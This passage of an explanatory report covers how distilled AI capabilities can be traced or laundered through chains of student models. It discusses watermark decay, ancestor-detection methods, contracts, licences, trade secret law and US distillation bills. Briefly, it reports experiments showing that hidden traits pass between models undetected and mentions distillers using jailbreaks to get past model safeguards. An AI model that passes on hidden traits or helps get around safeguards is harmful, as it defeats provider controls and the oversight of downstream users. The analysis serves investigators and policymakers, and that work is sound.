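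The models had also inherited more than their answers showed. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, the tenth generation stopped naming owls, but the models' internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on all twenty test questions. An investigator who questioned P in the wrong setting could therefore miss an inherited trait. Measuring internal activity requires the weights of both the suspect and the teachers, which outsiders rarely have.

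Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so the 21.1 percent is not an estimate for a typical chain. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of usable answers ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. They also tested only one harmless trait and used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They report that one other group found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and another found it reliably only with low-rank training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven further tasks, so the effect is at least not limited to animal preferences.

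*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. Vo and colleagues cite one experiment in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different designs. T is proprietary, so S1 almost certainly started from another base, and the number experiments provide little evidence about the step from T to S1. But S1 and S2 could easily both be fine-tunes of Qwen. S2 might then acquire traits from S1 that inspecting S2's training text would not reveal.

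Mansurov and colleagues saw something similar with knowledge. When they replaced every answer option in the medical questions with random characters, the student model still scored 56.57 percent on the leaked test.

### How fast a watermark might fade

In the earlier watermark test example, 28 percent of a student's tokens were green instead of the expected 25, an excess of 3 percentage points, and testing 5,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 0.00012. Suppose that student is S1, and S2 is a student of S1. Nobody has measured how much of the excess S2 would keep. If each further round of distillation keeps 30 percent of the previous excess, it falls to 0.9 percentage points in S2 and 0.27 in a student of S2.

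The p-value is exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of test tokens and ε is the excess. To keep the same p-value, nε² must stay the same, so the number of tokens has to rise with the square of the loss:

n = 5,000 / r^(2h)

where r is the share of the excess that each hop keeps and h is the number of hops after S1. At r = 0.3, each hop makes the test about 11 times longer. The result depends heavily on r, as a comparison with 90 percent retention shows.

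| Model tested | Excess if r = 0.3 | Tokens needed | Excess if r = 0.9 | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.03 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 5,000 |
| S2 | 0.009 | 55,600 | 0.027 | 6,200 |
| A student of S2 | 0.0027 | 617,000 | 0.0243 | 7,600 |

A large AI company could afford 617,000 test tokens but might not be able to use that many. If the green list depends on one preceding token, the test needs passages that end in different tokens, so a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows at most 150,000 passages. At that limit, an excess of 0.0027 gives a p-value of about 0.11, or 0.008 by a more exact calculation, and neither would justify an accusation. A green list that depends on several preceding tokens allows more test passages, but student models learn that kind of watermark less readily.

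Mixing training sources weakens the signal in the same way if inheritance is proportional. If D supplied only a tenth of S1's training answers and the rest were unmarked, S1's own excess would be 0.003, and the test would need 500,000 tokens.

However, real inheritance may not be proportional to the share of marked training data. In the PROSE experiments, Sun and colleagues found the planted writing habit in 78 of 100 test answers when a tenth of the training questions came from the marked subject, and in only 93 when four-fifths did. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found the "watermark basin" test no better than chance when at most a tenth of the answers carried the mark.

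Retention may also change from one round to the next, as it did with the owls. te Lintelo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two models with watermarked weights on ordinary web text. After 1,000 steps, the share of texts the test detected had fallen from 95 to 60 percent for one model and from 92 to 66 percent for the other, with most of the loss in the first 500 steps. If a watermark inherited through text also lost most of its strength in the first round and little afterwards, the 30 percent assumption would be far too pessimistic for S2. It would be too optimistic if S2's developer took only answers in which S1's bias was weak, such as short pieces of code.

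### Models with several ancestors

A model can have more than one ancestor. If S2's developer started from Qwen, then P descends from both S2 and Qwen, and a test that reports only the closest match would miss Qwen. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that returns a set of ancestors.

The investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect and to a pool of candidate models, and measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's. If the closest candidate stands out from the pool by more than chance would explain, the investigator selects it and repeats the test on the others. The investigator estimates the effect of chance by shuffling the measurements among the candidates 1,000 times. The process ends when no remaining candidate stands out.

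Suppose P gives the same next token as S2 on 62 percent of prompts, as Qwen on 51 percent, and as each of eight other models on about 40 percent. The first round would select S2 and the second would select Qwen. The third would select no model, because the remaining eight all match P at about the same rate.

The method comes with a guarantee:

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

Here M* is the set of true ancestors in the pool, M̂ is the set the method returns, and α is the error rate the investigator accepts. With α at 0.05 and enough prompts, M̂ should include every true ancestor at least 95 percent of the time.

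That guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so a method that always returned the entire pool would satisfy it. Excluding innocent models also requires every true ancestor to be closer to the suspect than every innocent model by some gap. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts. An innocent model from the same family as a true ancestor may leave almost no gap.

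Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 small models from Hugging Face. With 50 candidates, including two true ancestors, it found both in 96 percent of cases and returned an average of 2.1 models. The proof doesn't fully cover this result, because it defines the true ancestors as the candidates closest to the suspect, all at the same distance. But the paper's measurements show that a model resembles its grandparent less than its parent, so the evidence that the method finds grandparents is experimental. Qiu and colleagues had too few chains with three ancestors to test those.

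A larger obstacle to tracing laundering is that the method counts only fine-tuning, compression and similar modifications of a model as ancestry. It might link P to S2 and Qwen, but the experiments give no evidence that it would find T. It also can't identify an ancestor that the investigator left out of the pool.

Separating several teachers that supplied only text is even harder. Liu and colleagues tried to determine whether DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had taught two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Their method could identify the true teacher "to some extent" but only partly separate the contributions of several teachers. Hidden reasoning also makes a teacher's influence harder to measure. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, OpenAI's o1 ranked low as a possible teacher of the company's GPT-OSS models, but the test tends to underestimate o1's influence because o1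 doesn't show its original reasoning.

### Three rules for tainted money

Courts and financial investigators also have to deal with mixed sources. If a thief deposits stolen money in an account that already holds legitimate money and then spends half the balance, they have to decide which money the thief spent.

Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *Bitcoin Redux*, describe two rules that researchers had already applied to bitcoin. Under "poison", any tainted input taints the whole output. Under "haircut", each output has the same tainted share as the inputs combined. They prefer a third rule, "first in, first out", which treats the first money into an account as the first to leave. An English judge applied this rule to a failed bank's accounts in 1816.

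*Making Bitcoin Legal*, by Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, gives the example of a payment that combines three stolen bitcoins followed by seven good ones. The poison method marks all ten as stolen, and the haircut method marks each as 30 percent stolen. The first in, first out method marks the first three to leave as stolen and the other seven as clean.

The choice of rule greatly affects how far taint spreads. In 2012, thieves took 46,653 bitcoins from customers of the hosting company Linode. By 2016, according to *Making Bitcoin Legal*, the theft had tainted 2,694,051 addresses under the haircut rule and 371,544 under first in, first out. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, explains that the poison rule eventually blacklists millions of addresses, while haircut spreads the taint too thinly to be much use.

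First in, first out is a convention that doesn't show which coins the thief "really" spent. In 1991, an English appeal court held that judges shouldn't apply it where the result would be impracticable or unjust.

Suppose S1's developer fine-tuned it on a million answers, 100,000 of them from D. Under the poison rule, S1 is entirely tainted, and so are S2, P and anything that later learns from them. An investigator would only have to prove that the developer used D. But the rule would treat S1 like a model that had learned only from T. Like the Treasury's ownership method, it would also eventually cover most new models.

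Under the haircut method, S1 is 10 percent tainted. If S1 supplied half of S2's training answers, S2 would be 5 percent tainted. Anyone with the training records could calculate these shares, but, like the ownership calculation, they wouldn't measure what T contributed.

The first in, first out rule can't sensibly be applied here. The developer's records may show that D came first in training, but S1 doesn't use D up by answering questions. The same weights produce every answer, so the tainted answers never run out and give way to clean ones. Training order does leave a trace, but the trace is stronger for the most recent text, which is the reverse of the rule.

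### Why capability is harder to trace than money

Tracing works for bitcoin because the amount of tainted money stays the same however often it changes hands, apart from complications over transaction fees. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) explains that each bitcoin consists of 100 million units called satoshis, each with a unique public history. Under a first-in, first-out rule, an investigator can follow a stolen satoshi forwards or trace a suspicious one back to its origin without losing information.

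Distillation copies a capability, so after S1 learns from T's answers, both models have it, and publishing S1's weights could give it to thousands of people. A court can return stolen bitcoins to their owner, but deleting S1 would return nothing to T's provider, and S2 would still work.

A developer can also acquire the same ability independently. Suppose S1 learns to fix a certain kind of software bug from D in January, and by June it has had enough reinforcement learning on such bugs that it would have learned the skill without D. D helped S1 learn the skill sooner, but it's no longer clear that the skill depends on T. Tracing stolen bitcoin doesn't raise this problem, because earning other bitcoin legitimately doesn't change the stolen bitcoin's history.

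There is also no unit for measuring T's contribution. Suppose S1 solves 70 percent of a set of programming problems, and an otherwise identical model trained without D solves 60 percent. D appears to have added ten points. But if the developer could have replaced D with answers from a freely licensed model and reached 69 percent, using T added only one point. These figures would also change with a different set of problems.

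## Contracts, licences and records of origin

A contract can avoid the need to measure how much T contributed to a later model. If S1's developer promises not to train on T's answers, training on any of them breaks the promise, even if S1's score doesn't improve.

Contractual tracing extends such promises along the whole chain. Each party states where its material came from, accepts limits on its use, and agrees, in a term called a flow-down clause, to impose the same limits on the next recipient. If every party had signed such a contract and kept to it, an investigator could follow the paperwork from P back to T without any statistics.

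### What the providers forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' answers, but the restrictions differ. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users from using answers to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers from accessing Claude to train competing models, reselling access without approval, or helping anyone else do either. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers from using Gemini to build models that compete with Google's service.

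Google (2026) goes further in its general terms, which took effect in July, and bans using its AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model. An insurer that trained an internal spam filter on text from the ordinary Gemini app would break this rule, even though the filter would compete with nobody. The filter would probably be allowed if the insurer got the same text through Google's service for developers. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which predate Google's terms, expressly permit such a filter as long as the customer keeps it in-house.

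Small differences in wording could decide a case about logs. OpenAI restricts what customers do with an answer, while Anthropic restricts the purpose for which they access Claude. A company that used Claude for ordinary programming and sold the transcripts a year later could argue that it never accessed Claude to train anything. Anthropic could reply that the sale supported the buyer's attempt to do so, but the buyer didn't access Claude either. A relay can't use this argument, because selling access to Claude itself breaks the ban on resale.

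Anthropic might not recover much money even if it sued a distiller and won. Its commercial terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, with no exception for training a competitor. A distiller that had paid $3 million in that period would owe at most $3 million in damages, however valuable the student model. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses, OpenAI can claim lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, and the liability cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, generally doesn't let people limit their liability for fraud, so Anthropic's cap might not apply to a distiller that used false identities. Anthropic can also suspend the account or ask for a court order.

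These terms do little to bind people who get a model's answers from a customer. OpenAI's business customers must not permit their users to train competing models, and Google makes developers responsible for how anyone they share Gemini's content with uses it. Both rules hold the customer responsible for what these people do, but don't require them to agree to anything. Google is stricter about the web search results that Gemini can add to an answer, and prohibits developers from letting any third party train on them.

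### Licences for open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't suspend anyone's account, so it relies on a licence. Some licences restrict distillation, while others explicitly allow it.

| Model | Licence | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and later | Meta's own | Allowed, but the name of a released model must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate Gemma falls under Google's terms |
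| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentions distillation |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | Allowed, though very large products built on the model must display its name |

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using their outputs to improve other companies' language models. In July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a rule that distributed models trained on Llama outputs must have "Llama" in their names. The rule is easy for developers to follow and useful to investigators, because the name shows every user where the student model came from. It is less clear whether a model trained on the student's outputs would also have to keep the name.

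The older Gemma licence comes closest to a flow-down clause for distillation. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter Legal Layer, explains that Google doesn't restrict Gemma's output in itself, so a user may publish a collection of Gemma's translations under a permissive licence. But if somebody trains a new model on that collection to imitate Gemma, the new model is a "Model Derivative" under Google's definition and is subject to all of Google's terms. Anyone who distributes a derivative must also bind the recipients to Google's restrictions on use.

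Legal Layer calls this a "viral licensing loop". The loop probably wouldn't hold up in court. The person who downloaded the translations may never have seen Google's terms, and Google can't create an agreement with a stranger by defining the stranger's model as a derivative of Gemma. Google has a better argument against people who copy Gemma's weights, because copying them may require its permission, though lawyers disagree over whether copyright protects weights.

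### Where the promises stop

Under the doctrine of privity, a contract generally binds only the people who made it. In the invented chain, T's provider has a contract with just one of the parties.

| Party | Has promised something to | Can T's provider enforce the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | T's provider | Yes, if it can find the operator |
| Data seller | The relay | No |
| S1's developer | The data seller | No |
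| S2's developer | S1's developer | No |
| Owner of P | S2's developer | No |

Even the relay's promise may be of little use. If the operator paid recruits to open the accounts, the recruits accepted the terms rather than the operator, and they probably can't pay damages. T's provider could argue that the recruits acted as the operator's agents, but it would first have to identify the operator.

The chain of promises breaks when D is sold. A flow-down clause would have helped only if the relay had put one in its contract with the data seller, and a relay already breaking its own contract has no reason to do that. Even if every contract had such a clause, each party could normally sue only the parties it had contracted with directly. English and American law let the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, so each contract would also have to name T's provider as having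 that right.

S2's developer may have permission for everything it did. If S1's developer publishes S1 under the MIT licence, anyone may distil it. S1's developer can't give away rights that belong to T's provider, but S2's developer has no obvious reason to suspect that anyone else has a claim.

People can sometimes be liable for breaches of contracts they never signed. If S1's developer had paid the relay to collect T's answers, knowing that T's terms forbade it, T's provider might sue the developer for inducing the breach. That claim is much harder to make against someone who bought a finished dataset on the open market.

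### When a later buyer "had reason to know"

Trade secret law can also apply to people who never agreed to a contract. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A person who acquires or uses a secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or electronic espionage. Reverse engineering, which is working out how a lawfully obtained product was made, does not count as improper means.

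Distillation looks rather like reverse engineering, since the distiller studies a model's answers to reproduce its behaviour. Legal Layer argues that a distiller loses the protection given to reverse engineering by knowingly breaking a ban on distillation, and that using false accounts makes the acquisition improper in any case. To support the first point, it cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which American courts enforced licence terms that customers had accepted but didn't hold that breaking those terms was theft of a secret. Legal Layer accepts that opponents would call its theory a contract claim in disguise, and that a court might agree if the distiller had not used false accounts.

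The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. A company used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website and rebuild the database behind it. Anyone could ask for a quote, but the courts found that the company had misappropriated the database by using bots to take so many. An appeals court upheld the finding in 2024. However, a student model doesn't reproduce a database entry by entry, and Legal Layer says nobody has tested whether the courts' reasoning extends to distillation.

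T's provider would also have to identify the secret. It can't easily be the answers, which the provider sells to the public, or the weights, which the student never receives. Legal Layer suggests the model's learned behaviour. Hidden reasoning seems a stronger candidate, because a distiller who extracted it would have taken something the provider had kept secret.

If a court accepted one of these theories, S1's developer might be liable despite having no contract with T's provider. The court would ask whether the developer could have noticed signs of the data's origin, such as a price one-tenth of the official one, a seller who refused to name the model, or an assistant in the dataset that called itself Claude. Legal Layer warns that ignorance of upstream licences rarely works as a defence in a corporate dispute, but also that proving a laboratory had reason to know is an "incredibly high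 bar" when somebody has cleaned, mixed and repackaged the data. The warning about ignorance fits a developer who ignored such signs. S2's developer never saw D and would be much harder to hold liable.

T's provider could improve its position by telling S1's developer that it had found its watermark in D, since the developer would then have reason to know from that point on. It is unclear how much a court would expect of a developer that had already trained a model in good faith. Publishing S1's weights could weaken the claim further, because information that becomes generally known is no longer secret.

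### Who could claim copyright

Copyright doesn't depend on a contract either, but it is of little use to T's provider. Legal Layer cites Louis Tompros, who teaches intellectual property at Harvard Law School, as saying that copyright protects human creations, so a provider may have no copyright in what its model wrote.

The providers have also given away whatever rights they had. OpenAI assigns its rights in an answer to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership. Anthropic assigns its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, so it could argue that a relay never received them. But Anthropic would then keep only the rights it started with, which may be none. Its terms assign its interest in the outputs, "if any".

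The relay's customers may have a better claim than T's provider. A log of programming work can include files that human programmers wrote, and copyright does protect those. If the relay copied and sold them without permission, the programmers could sue the data seller even though they had no contract with it.

Suing S1's developer for training on the files would be harder. In February 2025 a court in Delaware held that training a legal research tool on a competitor's material was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. Two later rulings, on generative models from Anthropic and Meta, treated training as fair use. The Delaware tool competed directly with the company whose material it used, but a coding model usually would not compete directly with the programmers whose files it learned from.

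### What a buyer of data can demand

S1's developer can find out more about D than T's provider can, because it can refuse to buy until the seller answers its questions. Legal Layer drafted a clause for model buyers that data buyers could adapt. The seller would promise that nobody had produced the material by breaching a third party's terms of use or violating its trade secret rights. This warranty would be more useful if it also named the model that wrote the answers, the companies that held the accounts, and the terms they had accepted, because such details are easier to disprove than a general assurance of lawful origin.

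To let the buyer check the details, the seller would supply generation logs giving each answer's date, model version, settings, and the identifier that providers' systems typically attach to a request. The provider could confirm, without naming the customer, that an identifier was genuine and belonged to a customer with permission to sell training data. This check would expose a relay that had substituted a cheaper model, because its identifiers would be missing or wrong. It would also expose a relay that had used the right model through false accounts, if the provider knew the accounts were false.

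Audit rights would let the buyer check a sample of the records. If a share f of the records are bad and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the records are bad, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 percent are bad, the chance falls to about 10 percent. An audit is therefore likely to catch a seller whose whole business depends on relays, but it would probably miss one that mixed a few relay logs into a large legitimate collection. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a bad record on sight.

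An indemnity makes the seller pay if somebody sues the buyer over the data. Suppose D cost $200,000, S1 cost $5 million to train, and a court orders the developer to withdraw S1. An indemnity capped at the price of D would cover 4 percent of the training cost. An uncapped one would be worth no more than the seller's assets, and a data seller can be a shell company. Legal Layer makes the same point about small model vendors. It adds that a vendor who doesn't know its own sources can't truthfully give the warranty, and suggests treating a refusal to sign as evidence about those sources.

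A deletion clause has to cover the models trained on the dataset as well as the dataset itself. Deleting D after the developer has trained S1 does not change S1, so the contract should say whether the developer must retrain S1 without D or stop selling it. Deletion can also destroy the evidence of what D contained, so an independent firm could keep a sealed copy.

These clauses protect a buyer that wants clean data, but a developer will not ask for them if it wants T's answers and would rather not know how the seller got them.

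### Licence terms that disappear along the way

Studies of public repositories suggest that licence terms often get lost even when nobody is trying to launder capabilities. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 percent of the cases where developers used a model in an application, they dropped restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

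That figure may overstate the number of real breaches. Developers often choose a licence with only their own code in mind, and an application that downloads a model when it runs may not distribute the model. But either way, the next user sees only the permissive licence and misses the warning.

Datasets have a similar problem. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on widely used hosting sites, more than 70 percent of licences were missing and error rates were above 50 percent. A developer who relied on those labels could break a licence without knowing it. The labels are also weak evidence against the developer, since everyone in the field has reason to know they are unreliable.

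Neither study covers private sales like that of D. Researchers can compare one licence with the next in public repositories, but they usually can't see private contracts.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A company can also leave a model's lawful origin unmentioned. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement didn't mention that the model had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours in the tool's network traffic, where the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed it the same day, and one of its founders said that leaving Kimi out had been a mistake.

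Cursor was allowed to use Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publishes the model for commercial use, and said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. It is unclear whether Cursor had to display Kimi's name. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) puts the licence's thresholds for this requirement at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at over $1 billion a year, or more than $80 million a month, so the public licence seems to have required the name. However, the partnership with Fireworks may have had its own terms, and Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of complaining.

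Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and says Cursor trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in conditions close to those of its own tool. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports a Cursor executive's estimate that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 44.2 for the previous Composer, but neither the scores nor the share of computing power shows how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi.

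The information came out mostly by luck. VentureBeat reports that the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and that Cursor soon blocked it again. No licence check or audit had revealed the base model. Moonshot or Fireworks could have named it, but neither had any obvious duty to tell Cursor's customers. The publicity seems to have had an effect, since the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, is public knowledge. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* identifies it as Kimi K2.5 again.

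Even a full account of Composer 2's base traces its origins back only one step. Cursor's report names Kimi K2.5, but Cursor may know nothing about any models whose answers were used to train Kimi. Nobody has shown that Kimi K2.5 was trained on the Claude answers that Anthropic says Moonshot collected. If it was, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American product through a Chinese model that the American company was entitled to use.

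### Records of origin

Several kinds of record could support the promises in these contracts. The simplest is a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its purpose, limits and training. An AI bill of materials is more structured, and resembles the component lists that software companies keep to find products affected by a security flaw. Chang and colleagues suggest that it could list base models, merges, major datasets, licences, the models that generated synthetic data, and any teachers or graders. It could also name whoever can still update the model after release.

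A signed manifest protects such a record from later changes. The data seller would list every file in D with its source and hash, then sign the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could check who had signed the list and whether any file had changed since. S1's bill of materials could then cite the hash of D, and S2's bill could cite S1's. If T's provider later obtained a copy of D, it could prove that S1's developer had declared that exact dataset.

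But a record proves only what somebody declared, which may be false. The data seller could sign a manifest stating that human programmers wrote every answer, and the signature would be valid even if they hadn't. The signature would still have some value, because the seller couldn't later deny making the statement. If the statement turned out to be false, the buyer would have good evidence for a claim under the warranty.

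The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, developers must state whether they trained on AI-generated data that they created or had somebody create on their behalf. If they did, they must name the models that generated it, where those models are on the market.

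This covers a laboratory that queries T itself, though the laboratory would have to admit publicly that it broke its contract with T's provider. S1's developer bought D ready-made, so it could argue that nobody created D on its behalf. D would then count as a private dataset obtained from another company, and the template allows a general description of such a dataset if it isn't publicly known. A truthful summary of S1's training might therefore not mention T.

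Chang and colleagues' study of Nemotron illustrates what a record of base models alone would miss. They compared the models by their weights and by their behaviour. The table gives the average share of Qwen models among the nearest relatives of each group, next to the share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue.

| Nemotron models that started from | By weights (Qwen is 12.0% of the catalogue) | By behaviour (Qwen is 14.9%) |
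|---|---|---|
| Qwen's weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama's weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The models that started from NVIDIA's own look no closer to Qwen in their weights than chance would suggest, but their behaviour is closer than chance would suggest. NVIDIA's documentation shows that it has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues caution that the difference may also come from the two catalogues, the methods or chance, since the NVIDIA groups contained only ten and nine models. If a bill of materials named only the base model, these models would appear to be entirely NVIDIA's.

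Definitions can leave out the same information. Cisco's published standard for deciding when one model descends from another accepts three kinds of evidence: documentation in which the developer names the parent and the method, direct verification of the weights, and third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. In unclear cases, Cisco labels the models independent, because a false link can lead to an accusation or a legal claim. This is sensible protection for innocent developers, but if the data seller never mentions T and S1's developer never asks, an inspector who follows the standard will record S1, S2 and P as independent of T.

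## From evidence to penalties

Courts generally require stronger evidence for harsher penalties, so a prosecutor needs a stronger case than a company suing for damages. Sanctions are an exception, because the US government can cut a foreign company off from American banks or chips on less evidence than a competitor would need to win damages from that company.

### What each penalty requires

A provider needs the least evidence to act. Its terms usually let it suspend an account on suspicion, and the customer can complain only afterwards. It can also restrict all users without suspecting any of them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes an Anthropic function called "preserved thinking", which restricts users from changing a conversation's history and so makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Developers with honest reasons to edit a conversation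 lose that option too.

To win damages in an American civil court, the provider must show that each part of its claim is more likely true than not. In a trade secret claim against S1's developer, for example, it would have to show that the developer used T's answers and had reason to know how the relay obtained them.

The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or might act against American security or foreign policy interests. The Treasury can freeze a company's American assets if it has reason to believe that the company meets the criteria in a law or executive order. Both departments can use secret evidence, and a court reviewing their decision mostly asks whether it was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

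A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but Sokhansanj explains why an ordinary distiller could escape it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as banning users from entering parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, not from using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with a genuine account is allowed to query the model, even if the terms forbid training on the answers.

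The case is stronger once the provider has banned the distiller, because someone who returns through false accounts is getting around a barrier. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A provider that records every ban is therefore also collecting evidence for a prosecutor.

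| Penalty | Who decides | Evidence required | When the accused can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | The provider | Whatever its terms allow | Afterwards |
| Damages | A judge or jury | More likely than not | Before the decision |
| Entity List | A committee of officials | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Usually afterwards |
| Frozen assets | The Treasury | Reason to believe the criteria apply | Usually afterwards |
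| Prison or a criminal fine | Usually a jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Before the decision |

### Combining pieces of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can raise the odds of guilt in the same way as flags on an account. Each piece multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of finding it if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the suspicion is false:

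new odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂

Suppose one developer in a hundred trains on answers from relays, so the starting odds that S1's developer did are 1 to 99. T's provider then finds its watermark in S1's answers. Its test detects the watermark in 50 percent of models trained on relay answers and in 1 percent of other models, mostly those trained on copies of T's answers from public websites. The ratio of these two rates is 50, which raises the odds to 50 to 99.

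A bank record shows that the developer also paid a data seller known to deal in relay logs. If 40 percent of guilty developers and 4 percent of innocent ones have made such a payment, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of guilt rise to 500 to 99, a probability of about 83 percent.

That is enough for a civil court to find that the developer used relay answers. It is not enough for a conviction, since about one in six developers with the same evidence against them would be innocent. It also doesn't show what the developer knew, which would take other evidence, such as emails with the seller.

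Suppose a test of writing style also links S1 to T. The test flags 80 percent of guilty models and 8 percent of innocent ones, so its ratio also appears to be 10. Multiplying by 10 again would raise the probability to 98 percent, but this would count much of the same evidence twice. An innocent model that carries T's watermark probably learned from public copies of T's answers, which would also have taught it T's style. If the style test flags 72 percent of such models, the correct ratio is 80/72, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 85 percent. It was right to count the bank record in full because public copies of T's answers don't cause anyone to pay a data seller.

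Published accusations can overlap in the same way, as Anthropic's September report and the joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI may do.

### The White House memorandum and two bills

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum describes campaigns, mainly by entities based in China, that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). ASIS International quotes the office's director, Michael Kratsios, as writing that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that the government should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the link between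 distillation and access to advanced chips.

Two bills would add penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the day before the memorandum came out. The vote on an amended version was 43 to 0, according to a page that tracks the bill (The Lobby, 2026). In August, four senators from both parties introduced a counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress could also attach either one to the annual defence bill, which had passed the full House by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

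As introduced, both bills would require officials to identify people behind "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of them. An attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities, without permission, to build or improve another model. The person must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or merely break terms that forbid training on the outputs. Both bills cover attackers from any foreign country, so a researcher in Germany who trained a small model on Gemini's answers against Google's terms could be covered, but an American start-up that did the same would not.

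Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume or timing, their focus on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. All of this evidence except the schedule comes from the provider's own logs, so officials should be as careful as the investigator who tested S1's answers not to count the same evidence twice. Neither bill sets a standard of proof or gives the accused a right to respond before officials name them publicly.

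Resellers fall under a separate term, "fraudulent account network provider", which covers foreigners who knowingly and intentionally sell or broker accounts that get people in countries such as China past a provider's location rules. The customers don't have to be distillers, so a Beijing relay that served only ordinary programmers would qualify. Services that only help people reach the internet for free expression are exempt. Officials would look for these resellers only among people who are based in a country of concern, take direction from an organisation there, or carry out attacks themselves. They might therefore miss an independent recruiter in Kenya who sold verified accounts to the relay.

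Neither bill mentions data sellers. In the invented chain, neither the seller nor S1's developer opened accounts at T or sent it prompts. The House bill defines an attack partly by the "querying" involved, so it is hard to apply to either of them. The Senate bill replaces "querying" with "extraction". This might cover a developer that ordered the answers from a relay, but one that bought a finished dataset could still argue that it had extracted nothing.

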